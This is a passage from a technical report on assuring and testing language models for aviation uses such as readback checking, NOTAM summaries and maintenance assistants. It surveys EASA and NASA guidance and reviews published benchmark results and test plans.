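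Many proposed assistants also rely on retrieval, in which ordinary software searches a set of approved documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. This part is much easier to assure because the maintenance assistant's developer can show which manual revision is in the collection and when it was last updated. Both details matter because an answer that matches an outdated manual perfectly could still lead to a faulty repair. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a chapter of the agency's software engineering handbook, recommends documenting the source of every retrieval collection and checking how well the search ranks the results.

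The table separates evidence a buyer can normally produce from evidence that requires the supplier's help or cannot be obtained at all.

| Part of the system | What the buyer can show | What the buyer cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Any summary the supplier provides | How well the data cover aviation; whether they include older test items |
| Training process | Any records the supplier provides | That a second training run would give a similar model |
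| Fine-tuning data | Origin, labels, coverage and every change made | How they interact with what the model had already learned |
| Retrieval documents | Source, revision and date; search results on test questions | That the model will always read the right passage correctly |
| Prompts and settings | Exact text, values and history | That every untested rewording would be safe |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the file, if the buyer holds it | That a hosted model has not changed |
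| Outputs | Error rates across the ODD | Behaviour on kinds of input that nobody tested |

### Keeping test items out of the training data

Independence means that the test set shares no items with the training data. Otherwise, the model may have memorised the answer to a test question. EASA suggests that some overlap might be acceptable in low-criticality uses, but an applicant without access to the pretraining data cannot measure the overlap.

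Public material is particularly risky as test data because the supplier may have trained the model on the same documents. A flight-deck assistant tested on archived notices and published accident reports could identify a closed runway from a well-known accident in its training data, without reading the notice correctly. Private recordings are safer, but the company would have to know that nobody had shared them.

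The best solution is to freeze the model before collecting the test data. A recording made in March cannot have been in the training data of a model whose file has not changed since January. The company can prove this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any digit of the file changes. This gives strong evidence that the test data is independent of the training data, without access to the supplier's data.

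A new test item can still be almost identical to an old one, because airports reissue notices with only the dates changed and controllers repeat standard phrases thousands of times. The company should remove close copies of older public documents from the test set and report results separately for unusual items.

Keeping test questions out of the training data is harder with a hosted model, because the questions have to pass through the supplier's computers. Unless the contract forbids it, the supplier might keep the questions and use them to train the next version. The company would then need a new test set for every update.

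### Making the output repeatable

Investigators may need to reproduce an output that misled a crew, and testers need to know that a correct result will stay correct. Random word selection makes both harder. Suppose the model misinterprets a certain radio call in one run out of 20. A single test run has a 5% chance of finding the problem, and a tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance. If the developer turns random selection off, the model should get that call either always right or always wrong, so one run is enough.

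Even then, the output can vary slightly because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only four significant digits, adding 10,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 10,000, because each 4 would be lost to rounding. Adding the two fours first would give 10,010. Processors that split the work differently add the same numbers in different orders. A hosted service may also process several customers' requests together, so the order can depend on how busy it is. Most of these differences are harmless, but one can change a word in the output when two choices are almost equally probable.

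A company that holds the weights can keep the model file, software, processor and settings unchanged, which covers nearly everything that affects the output. A company using a hosted service depends on the supplier to keep an exact version available and to say when anything changes. The contract should cover both, along with how long the supplier will keep the version running. NASA advises projects to plan for changes of supplier, price and interface, and for the model's retirement. A supplier could retire a model used in an approved aviation system long before the aircraft or tower equipment reaches the end of its life.

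Configuration management means recording exactly which version of each part is in use and controlling every change. EASA extends it to the data sets and the tools that process them. NASA's list of items to control is better suited to large models because it also includes prompts, retrieval settings, tool definitions, filters, tests and outside services. Even adding one word to the prompt should go through the same change process as a new version of the code.

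The amount of repeated work depends on the change. EASA discusses four cases, which would affect the listener as follows.

| Change | Example | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | The listener moves to another airport | Almost everything from the ODD and data collection onwards, though the architecture can stay the same |
| Function | It starts checking take-off clearances as well | Everything |
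| Development environment | The developer updates the training software | Training, model tests, conversion and tests on the operational computer, but no new data |
| Operational computer | The tower installs a new processor | Conversion and tests on the new computer |

None of these cases fits a supplier's new model version well. The purpose, place and computer are the same, but the weights may be completely different. The cautious approach is to treat the new version as a new model and repeat the assessment and all the output tests. How an authority approves such updates in service is a separate matter.

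### How current guidance treats bought language models

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 goes further than the 2024 paper. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The post does not give the limits, so an applicant should look for them in the final issue, or ask EASA, before choosing a model.

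The post also describes two proposals that could help these applicants. One would let them use evidence from service experience, including shadow operation, in which the system runs on live data without affecting operations. The other would give credit for net safety benefit by letting a special EASA board lower a qualifying system's required assurance level by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not drop below a fixed minimum.

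That credit might matter a great deal for the flight-deck assistant. If its errors count as hazardous, a one-step reduction would move it from level B, which is closed to AI for now, to level C. But the separate limit on off-the-shelf models could still rule the assistant out.

The industry standard will probably arrive before binding rules for language models. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, is preparing it with SAE International as ED-324 and ARP6983. *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible, gives the group's subject as the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. The group covers both aircraft and ground systems.

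ED-324 was still a draft in autumn 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and a report on use cases by the end of June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without worked examples. A separate report will cover what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. None of the group's listed documents is specifically about language models, and an applicant should not assume that following ED-324 will resolve the problems of using a purchased model.

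NASA's guidance explicitly covers large pretrained models, including those used through an online service. It recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls. A safety case sets out the hazards, the protections against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. The guidance applies to NASA's own projects, not to airline or air traffic approvals, but its lists of records are a useful starting point for a supplier contract.

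The same guidance is less consistent about what a safety case can achieve. In one place, NASA writes that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. In another, it allows AI in safety-critical code if the project has a reviewed plan for development, training and testing and can explain why it needs AI. NASA probably means that such use is possible but exceptional, with each project arguing its own case.

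### How critical a use this evidence could support

Some would allow bought models only where errors have little effect. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. EASA's 2024 paper initially restricts unsupervised learning to level D or its equivalent for air traffic systems, partly because limits on generalisation are harder to establish. Pretraining on unlabelled text resembles unsupervised learning in this respect, so an authority could apply the same restriction to a language model.

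Without the training records, a reviewer cannot independently find the gaps between the test cases. The supplier may know that its model was trained on very little speech from some regions, but the airport might discover this only after an error.

The opposing view is that the missing records would be less useful than they seem. A reviewer could spend years reading a large model's pretraining data without learning whether the model will understand "closed except for arrivals with prior permission". Testing the model on a few thousand well-chosen notices would be a better way to find out. The FAA's interest in validating some algorithms as black boxes reflects similar reasoning.

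Service experience can add to this evidence, but the more severe the effects of an error, the more flight hours are needed. Suppose an airline runs a frozen version of an assistant on 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. One error-free year would give 300,000 flight hours, just enough to support a claim of no more than one serious error in 100,000 hours, the target for major effects. Supporting the target for hazardous effects would take 100 error-free years. The count would restart with each new model version, and someone would have to check the outputs closely enough to notice errors.

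Black-box evidence is therefore reasonable up to level C, provided the company holds a frozen copy of the model, collects its test data afterwards and gives the model a narrow job with answers people can check. The listener could meet these conditions while controllers still check every readback. The case is weaker for the flight-deck assistant because a fluent summary can hide an omission, and judging thousands of summaries takes much longer than comparing runway numbers. For either system, a hosted model that the supplier can change without notice should stay at level D or below.

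## Testing models for air traffic control

An airport that wants to use the taxi listener needs to know how often it will get the safety-critical parts of a radio call wrong. The usual measures for speech and language systems are little help here, because they count an error in a greeting the same as an error in a runway number.

### How the usual measures mislead

Word error rate is the standard measure for speech recognition. It counts the words that the recogniser changed, dropped or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. Consider this 16-word call:

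> Speedbird two seven one, taxi via alpha, hold short of runway two seven left, good morning.

A speech recogniser that drops "good morning" from a 16-word transmission has a word error rate of 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5%. One that writes "right" instead of "left" has a rate of only 6.25%, but it transcribes the wrong runway.

A high word error rate can also be harmless. A speech recogniser that writes "27L" for "two seven left" gets three words wrong but preserves the meaning. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports fairly large word error rates on pilots' radio calls, yet a language model accurately identified the speakers and their intentions from the transcripts.

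Average accuracy depends on the share of wrong readbacks in the test, so a useless listener can still score well. If 1% of readbacks are wrong, as at the example airport, a listener that never raises an alert is 99% accurate. A listener that always raises an alert is 70% accurate on a test where 70% of readbacks are wrong.

Many studies report an F1 score instead. It combines precision (the share of the model's reported items that are correct) with recall (the share of real items that the model found). F1 exposes a system that always or never raises an alert, but it usually gives a missed greeting the same weight as a missed runway.

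### A test on Singapore ground-control calls

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a score that depends on the consequences of each error. The paper tests the score on 1,000 messages, about 1.2 hours of speech, from three ground-control frequencies at Singapore Changi Airport. Eleven language models received an exact transcript of each message and had to identify the speaker, the type of action (such as hold, taxi or give way) and details such as the call sign and runway.

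To set the weights, five licensed tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it would matter if someone missed or misunderstood each kind of detail. A call sign has a weight of 1.00, a runway or a condition 0.95, a taxiway 0.90, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. Each type of action also has a list of critical details. The score for one message is

score = *r* × (total weight of the critical details the model got right ÷ total weight of all the critical details).

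If the model identifies the action correctly, *r* is 1. Otherwise *r* is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. The risk score is the average over all messages, and higher is better. Each message also gets a strict score, which is 1 if the action and every critical detail are right, and 0 otherwise.

For a hold instruction, the critical details are the call sign and the boundary, the point that the aircraft must not pass. The published weights do not include one for a boundary, but 0.95 is a reasonable assumption because a runway and a condition both have that weight. If the model gets the action and the call sign right but misses the boundary, the score is

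1 × 1.00 ÷ (1.00 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

Under the weighted score, the model earns about half marks for knowing that an aircraft must stop but not where. The strict score is 0, which is closer to how a controller would judge the answer. A single error lowers the weighted score less when the instruction is longer. For example, a model that gets only the runway wrong in a taxi instruction with all five critical details earns 0.78.

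The table shows eight of the eleven models. The F1 score covers all details, weighted equally, and the time is the average per message.

| Model | F1 for details | Risk score | Strict score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 8.0 |
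| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 5.2 |

DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5.1 have almost the same F1 score, but GPT-5.1 got more than four times as many messages completely right. A buyer who compared only F1 scores would miss this difference.

The eleven models were good at call signs, and the leading ones often exceeded 94% accuracy. They did much worse on runways, and several got fewer than one in five right. All of them were also too slow for the listener, which must display an alert within two seconds.

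The results were far worse when the team started from the audio. Five speech recognisers transcribed the recordings, and GPT-4o mini interpreted the transcripts. Its risk score fell from 0.45 to between 0.04 and 0.07 with four versions of Whisper, and to 0.01 with wav2vec2. The strict score was 0.00 with all five. Speech recognition also added up to 1.1 seconds per message.

### How much the Singapore results prove

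The voice test shows that an off-the-shelf speech recogniser connected to an off-the-shelf language model cannot be relied on to understand a ground controller. The test leaves open how well a purpose-built system would do, because nobody had tuned the recognisers or the language models for air traffic control, and GPT-4o mini is a small, older model that was already among the weaker ones on perfect transcripts.

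Some of the strict failures may also come from formatting. The scoring requires more than 90% of the words in a detail to match the annotator's version, so a model that writes "20C" could fail where the annotator wrote "two zero center". Chang and colleagues attribute the collapse to transcription errors, but the only critical detail in a "stand by" message is the call sign, and it would be surprising if five recognisers got almost none of those right.

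The test data also has few examples of the details that matter most, with runways making up only 68 of the 4,779. By the 3/*p* rule, a model that got all 68 right could still have a true error rate of more than 4% on runways. The weights come from five controllers at one airport, who may not share the priorities of controllers in Singapore.

The team answered some of these objections in a follow-up, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026). They collected ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India, and tested newer models on a different set of 500 messages from the United States and Europe, again using written transcripts. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from May.

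The follow-up replaces the weighted average with a weighted geometric mean, in which one serious miss pulls down the whole score. Each correct detail counts as about 1 and each missed detail as 0.00001. With the same weights as before, the hold instruction with a missing boundary now scores

0.00001^(0.95 ÷ 1.95) ≈ 0.004

instead of 0.51. This agrees better with expert judgement. When controllers rated 200 model outputs for acceptability, their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the new score and 0.44 with ordinary F1.

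Newer models did better on the same 500 messages, but not by enough. GPT-5.1 had a strict score of 0.36 and GPT-5.4 had 0.44. Adding air traffic rules and worked examples to the prompt helped more, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's strict score from 0.41 to 0.61, the best in the study. Across four models, the share of headings that exactly matched the annotation rose from 21% to 77%. Many answers to the original prompt had the right number in the wrong field, which supports the suspicion that formatting caused some of the errors.

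Fine-tuning also made small models competitive. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's strict score from 0.08 to 0.40, and fine-tuning that penalised errors in critical details more heavily raised it to 0.58. An applicant could also keep a frozen copy of such a model, but not of GPT-5.4.

A strict score of 0.61 is still far too low for a listener that extracts the details from two messages and compares them. If errors in the two messages are independent, the listener would extract both correctly only 0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 37% of the time, and most of the other exchanges would produce a false alert. To keep false alerts to 1% of correct readbacks, it would need a strict score of about 0.995 on each message. The requirement may be a little lower, because the listener needs only four kinds of detail and some errors would cancel out.

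### Tests of readback checking

A model can instead compare the instruction and readback directly. Chang and colleagues also tested this, using 1,000 pairs. They wrote 700 wrong readbacks, with changes such as a different altitude, a swapped call sign or a missing condition, and 300 correct ones, some with filler words or unusual number formats.

Without fine-tuning or examples, six models correctly judged 71% to 79% of the pairs. Calling every readback wrong would score 70%. Fine-tuned small models reached 93% to 95%.

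The models also had to rate how dangerous each error was. GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of all pairs, while Qwen-Plus did so in 5%. The two models had almost identical scores for extracting details from instructions, so testing extraction alone would not have revealed this difference.

The models consistently had trouble with missing conditions. "Cross runway two seven" and "cross runway two seven after the landing Airbus" share most of their words, but a pilot given the first instead of the second could cross while the Airbus is landing.

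Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a readback checker that is closer to a finished listening tool. A small classifier makes a first judgement. Software then finds similar past exchanges, and a language model uses them as examples when it compares the intention and details of the two messages. The checker can also label an exchange as something other than a readback, which matters because a reply such as "say again" should not trigger an alert.

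The full system chose the correct label out of five for 91% of 1,140 exchanges based on real Chinese radio traffic. The classifier alone reached 87%, and a set of handwritten rules reached 26%. For readbacks with a wrong detail, adding the language model raised the share labelled correctly from 72% to 91%.

But the checker still mislabeled nearly one in ten of those readbacks, and Deng and colleagues had created the errors by altering correct readbacks. The checker also worked from transcripts that trained controllers had prepared. A faster version took 3.17 seconds per exchange and was 88% accurate. The team considers this fast enough because an aircraft takes several seconds to respond to an instruction, but it exceeds the listener's two-second limit even without the time needed for speech recognition.

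### Accents, noise and missing audio

Tuning a recogniser on real control-room speech greatly reduces its errors. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (Bagat, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 63% on recordings from seven airports. Training it on only 72 minutes of similar recordings cut the rate to 23%. This suggests that the collapse in the Singapore voice test was due in large part to the use of untuned recognisers.

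Real recordings are scarce, so the team also generated artificial ones. Adding speech with a range of non-native accents reduced the rate slightly further, to 21.6%, while adding speech converted to a native accent raised it to 25.9%. When the team trained only on computer-generated voices, adding radio filtering and background noise lowered the rate from 54% with clean audio to 34%.

These averages do not show whether the recogniser works equally well for everyone. The recordings have no information about the speakers' native languages, so Bagat and colleagues could not report results by accent. Tuning could have improved recognition greatly for most pilots and hardly at all for some.

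Public data sets also tend to leave out the calls that are hardest to understand. The Singapore team removed messages without an identifiable call sign. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) assembled 203 hours of speech to help models recognise call signs. It excluded noisy recordings from its training data and kept only clips with a recognisable call sign, even for testing. Such filters make sense when building a data set, but they could remove a call like the one at Naha, where an unintelligible sound replaced the start of the readback.

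A recogniser can use other information to fill gaps in the audio. ATCCaps, for example, uses a list of nearby aircraft to work out which call sign a speaker probably said. This helps when the controller is talking to one of those aircraft. Supplying the controller's instruction as well is riskier, because the recogniser may then fill gaps in the readback with the expected words.

Models that take audio directly could avoid some transcription errors, because they can use the sound when a word is unclear. ATCCaps pairs recordings with written descriptions, so that a model can match a sound to a call sign without a transcript, but matching call signs is much easier than checking a whole readback. A direct audio model may be harder to diagnose, since it need not produce a transcript that a tester can inspect. The applicant should have the model output the four details it recognised in each message,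 and score those as well as the alerts.

### Combining radio calls with aircraft tracks

A crew can read back an instruction correctly and then do something else, as at Haneda. A system that also tracks the aircraft's position could catch this. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines speech with ADS-B, the position signals that aircraft broadcast.

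In this system, a recogniser transcribes each call, and the language model only turns the transcript into a structured record, such as "controller told this aircraft to descend to this level". Ordinary software then adds the aircraft's movements and checks everything against fixed rules. One rule requires a matching readback within 30 seconds of a descent instruction, and another forbids an aircraft from entering a runway without permission. Each alert identifies the broken rule and the evidence, so a controller can see why it appeared.

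The team tested the system on three busy hours of real traffic at an airport near Pittsburgh. An annotator who had not seen the system's output found 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks. The system had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79, which corresponds to finding 11 of the 12 and raising about three false alerts. This is encouraging for a test with real audio, but with only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 62%.

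Those figures come from the larger of two models that the team recommends. For live use, the team suggests the smaller, faster one, which had a recall of only 0.67. The larger model usually took about 1.6 seconds to interpret a transcript, but its slowest response took nearly five. A tester who checked only the typical time would conclude that the larger model might just meet a two-second limit.

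Letting the larger model reason at length before answering lowered its recall from 0.92 to 0.58 and raised its typical response time to 38 seconds.

Luvini and colleagues also created 1,495 artificial situations by altering real events, and the rule checker was correct in all of them. This is good evidence that the rules work when their inputs are correct, but it does not test speech recognition. In a reconstruction of the 2006 Comair accident in Kentucky, where a crew took off from the wrong runway, the system raised a wrong-runway alert 19 seconds before the impact. However, because the reconstructed track was too coarse, the system took 36 seconds after the aircraft crossed the holding point to recognise that it had entered the runway. A listening system that uses surface tracks would therefore need its position data tested too.

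*AIRHILT* (2025) describes a testbed that combines speech recognition, ADS-B tracks and aircraft detection in camera images to advise pilots and controllers.

### Detecting danger at airports without a tower

At many small airports, pilots coordinate by announcing their positions on a shared radio frequency. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot danger in these calls. GPT-4o wrote radio transcripts for invented situations at Half Moon Bay in California, and people with flying experience checked them. Six models then read each transcript along with a weather report and classified the situation as normal or dangerous.

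The test had 94 situations, 63 of them dangerous. The table shows each model with the prompt that gave its best overall result.

| Model | Dangers missed, out of 63 | False alarms, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 detected every danger in the test and looks safest by that measure, but it also raised an alarm in a third of the normal situations. Normal situations are far more common in real life than in this test, so most of the alarms pilots heard would be false. Despite the perfect detection score, the model's true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

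Small changes to the prompt had large effects. With step-by-step prompting, Mistral's F1 score for danger was 0.92 without examples and 0.09 with six. In a version of the test with three categories, the model's reasoning often identified the right hazard but its final answer left it out, so a tester who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

These results are probably optimistic because the team chose the best prompt for each model using the same 94 situations that produced the scores, and because the main test used clean transcripts. In separate tests with computer-generated voices, performance declined only gradually as the team added steady noise, but real radio has clipped words and overlapping speakers.

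Darrell and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one real recording with weather, aircraft tracks and an image of the local chart. The model correctly identified a right-of-way violation. However, one pilot had said on the radio that another aircraft had turned in front and might force a go-around. The transcript alone may have been enough to identify the violation, so the example does not show that the model used the tracks or the chart.

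### Language models in the controller's seat

Issuing instructions is harder to test than understanding them, because several different instructions may be safe at the same moment. A model's reply could therefore differ from the real controller's and be just as good, though a difference of a single digit could also make it dangerous.

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues tested nine models as controllers for one real flight, a Cessna tour of the San Francisco Bay area (*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, August 2026). Each model had to answer the pilot's 36 recorded calls one at a time. The team tried five prompts, with and without a transcript of another flight as an example. They ran each conversation with the model's own earlier replies as the history, and again with the real controller's replies. The models produced 19,440 replies in total.

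GPT-5.5 graded a selection of the models' replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for both call sign handling and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. The models sounded like controllers but often gave the wrong instruction. This is dangerous because a fluent reply gives a pilot little reason to question it.

A human expert graded 180 of the replies more generously than GPT-5.5 did, giving them an average of 3.79 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89. Both still scored correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which may have increased their agreement. The graded replies were the ones most similar to the real controller's, so the models' typical replies were probably worse.

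Longer instructions did not solve the problem. With the most detailed prompt, the models began to answer only "Roger", and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one case, a model failed to hand the flight over to the next airport. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controller's fixed this, but the real replies included wind and pressure readings, and the models began to invent their own. A test of single replies would have missed both effects.

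Automatic similarity measures were a poor guide to the quality of individual replies. One measure, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts, had a correlation of only 0.09 with GPT-5.5's grades. Nearly all air traffic messages score as similar on this measure, including those with the wrong altitude.

The test was unfair to the models because they had no radar picture or live weather, so they could not have known the right answer to some calls. The recorded pilot also could not object to a bad instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models should stay outside the control loop, and that future tests should supply live traffic data and a pilot who can respond. Researchers could run such a test in a simulator and count outcomes such as aircraft coming too close to each other or entering an occupied runway. The replies took 0.26 to 1.74 seconds,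 so speed was not the main obstacle.

### A test plan for the taxi listener

The listener must miss no more than 10% of the wrong readbacks that controllers fail to correct, raise false alerts on no more than 1% of correct readbacks, and show each alert within two seconds. The tester should measure the whole system, starting from the audio, on the computer that the tower will use. The limits below are illustrative, but each has a statistical basis.

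| What the test measures | Test cases | Limit for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readbacks that controllers missed | 61 from real traffic | At most 2 missed |
| Runway and hold-short errors | 300 staged | None missed |
| Wrong readbacks in each important group of calls | 61 staged per group | At most 2 missed |
| Correct readbacks | 3,000 from real traffic | At most 20 false alerts |
| Blocked or unreadable audio | 60 staged | "Not checked" appears every time |
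| Time from the end of the readback to the alert | Every alert in the test | None over two seconds |

If the test uses 61 cases instead of 30, the system can miss two and still meet the 10% limit with 95% confidence. Finding 61 uncorrected errors would take about 15,000 recorded exchanges, or five days of traffic, though the sample should be spread over several months. For the errors most likely to cause a collision, the system meets a stricter limit of 1% if it misses none in 300 staged cases. It meets the 1% limit on false alerts if it raises at most 20 in 3,000 correct readbacks.

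The groups should reflect the ways in which calls differ at the airport:

- the pilot's accent
- audio quality and overlapping calls
- the speed and length of the instruction
- the type of error, such as a wrong call sign, a wrong route or a missing condition
- the amount of traffic

The more groups are tested, the more likely an adequate listener is to fail at least one by chance. Suppose the listener's true miss rate is 2% in every group, well within the 10% limit. It would still miss more than two of 61 cases, and so fail, about 12% of the time in each group. With ten groups, it would fail at least one about 73% of the time. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, the chance of failing at least one of the ten would be about 4%. The applicant should agree with the authority in advance on what happens after a failure. A sensible rule would be to collect a larger, new sample for that group and count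 the original results too, because repeating the test until the listener passes would not show that it meets the limit.

The staged cases should include calls that could fool a model that guesses from context. A tester can take a correct readback, replace "hold short" with static, and check that the model does not fill in the missing words. The tester can also use two recordings that are identical except that one says "left" and the other says "right". The set should also include two aircraft with similar call signs, a crew that answers another crew's instruction, a pilot who corrects a mistake halfway through, and a readback that omits "after the landing Airbus".

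The tests should also include correct readbacks that are difficult to judge, such as the reordered and shortened ones that controllers accept, because a listener that flagged all of these could still pass the tests for missed errors. Simulators could help produce varied conversations. *ASTRA* (2026), for example, describes a simulator that uses automated pilots to train controllers in Singapore. However, a listener should have to pass tests with human voices as well as synthetic ones.

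A severity-weighted score is useful for comparing versions of the listener during development. The geometric form of the score is the better choice, with weights from controllers at the airport concerned. The tester should also record the strict score for each message, which shows whether a missed alert began with a misheard word or a faulty comparison. Acceptance should depend on the counts in the table, because good results on easy calls can hide a missed runway in any average. A listener that passes would be ready for shadow operation on live traffic, which will include kinds of calls that the staged tests did not cover.

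## Testing models that read flight documents, maintenance records, images and sensor data

A summary of notices or a suggestion about where to look for a fault does not have a single correct version the way a readback does. The flight-deck and maintenance assistants therefore need tests that break their work into smaller questions with definite answers, such as whether a summary mentions that the runway the crew intends to use is closed.

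### Reading notices to pilots

Notices to pilots (NOTAMs) are terse and full of abbreviations. For example, "RWY 17L/35R CLSD" means that a runway is closed. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could turn notices into records with separate fields for details such as the runway, its status and the aircraft affected. They used 10,000 notices from around the world. Two expert dispatchers independently worked out the right values, and a third settled any disagreements. A model's answer counted as correct only if the format and every field matched.

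DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 83% across four kinds of notice, and GPT-4o averaged 79%. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task averaged 76% but beat both on runway notices, with 84%. Some of the failures were probably harmless differences in format. But if a crew's choice depends on five notices, and errors are independent, a model that reads 83% of notices correctly will get all five right only 0.83⁵ ≈ 39% of the time.

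One of the team's examples is a notice that closes Choiseul Bay airport in the Solomon Islands to all operations without naming its runway. A system may record that the airport is closed but omit the runway. To address this, the team looked up the airport's runways in a database and gave them to the model with the notice. A test set should include many notices like this, which affect things they do not name.

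The prompt for runway notices told the models to treat a partial closure as a full one. This is cautious on an ordinary flight, but it could lead a crew with a fire on board to pass up a runway they could have used. An applicant who uses a public test should check that the test's "correct" answers suit the intended function.

Accuracy also depends on the subject of the notice. The same research group built a second set of 12,347 notices, described in *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five worked examples in the prompt, achieved the best F1 scores, which were 96% for landing aids, 84% for runways and taxiways, and 77% for airspace restrictions. The notices about airspace restrictions were longer, and the models had more rules to follow.

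The group also looked at rare but important details that standard fields leave out, such as a mention of snow. An expert marked these details in 500 notices, and a single language model found 83% of them. A chain of prompts for proposing and criticising candidates found 93%, but the group designed it for building data sets and did not measure its speed. The single model's 17% miss rate is a concern for summaries, because crews may most need the assistant when a notice is unusual.

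### Four tests for a summary

Dispatchers and pilots should list what a summary must include for each flight before they see one, because a fluent summary could influence their judgement. Testers can then make controlled changes to real sets of notices and weather reports.

| Error | Change to make | The assistant fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Add a notice closing the only long runway, at a different place in the list each time | The summary leaves out the closure |
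| Wrong applicability | Change only the aircraft type, date or runway, so that a notice stops applying | The summary still applies the notice to this flight |
| Outdated source | Include both a notice and a later one that cancels it | The summary reports the cancelled notice as current |
| Unsupported statement | Remove a closure from the set | The summary still reports it |

The applicability test should include notices that almost apply to the flight but don't. For example, one might close a runway only to aircraft with a larger wingspan, and another might end ten minutes before the crew's expected arrival. Notices give times in UTC, so the test should also include airports where the local date differs from the UTC date.

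These planted changes make large tests practical. The error budget could require as many as 30,000 error-free summaries, which experts would need thousands of hours to check. Because the tester knows exactly what changed, software can do much of the checking. However, it will find only the errors that the tester thought of, so people still need to compare a random sample of summaries with the originals, sentence by sentence.

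Testers should score retrieval separately from the model's answers. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) cites earlier research showing that retrieval often gets worse when a question depends on several sources or on whether a source is still valid. It also cites evidence that many wrong or incomplete answers begin with poor retrieval. Testers should therefore record which documents the search returned, so that developers know whether to fix the search or the model.

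A test's answer key can contain errors, and agreement between models can help find them. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and ground operations. The best model scored 82.7%, compared with about 95% for aviation professionals in an informal quiz. When nearly all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, Brooker and Hughes checked the regulations and found that the key was wrong on two questions. Such agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, however. On another question, almost every model chose to place safety cones at the wingtips, which is common practice, but the source manual required one under the tail.

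### Emergency procedures and diversion advice

An assistant that helps with procedures has to get every step right for the particular aircraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated cockpits of a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. Each model acted as the monitoring pilot, reading instruments and setting switches while someone else flew, and attempted 73 emergency tasks three times each. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal without breaking a safety rule. A dangerous action counted as a violation even if the model later corrected it.

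The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs but completed only 53.4% of tasks on all three attempts. A tester who ran each task once could easily have passed the model on procedures it sometimes gets wrong. In two-thirds of failed runs across all models, the model achieved the critical result, such as restarting the engine, but left other required items undone.

The models had no handbook to consult, so the results reflect what they know more than how well they follow a document. The results also show what could happen when a search fails and the model relies on general knowledge. Some actions that were reasonable in general contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. Because the reasons for these actions recurred across models, a second model might approve the first one's mistake.

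There is less evidence on diversion advice. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4o to a flight simulator, aircraft manuals, flight data, and information on the weather and runways at nearby airports. Three professional pilots flew two simulated emergencies, a fuel imbalance during cruise and a double hydraulic pump failure on approach. They liked how the assistant compared diversion airports, and those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster.

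Three pilots are too few to show a benefit. The study also gave no error rates, which matter because acting quickly on bad advice is worse than acting slowly. The pilots asked for notices and more information on runway directions. Without notices, the assistant could recommend an airport whose runway is closed.

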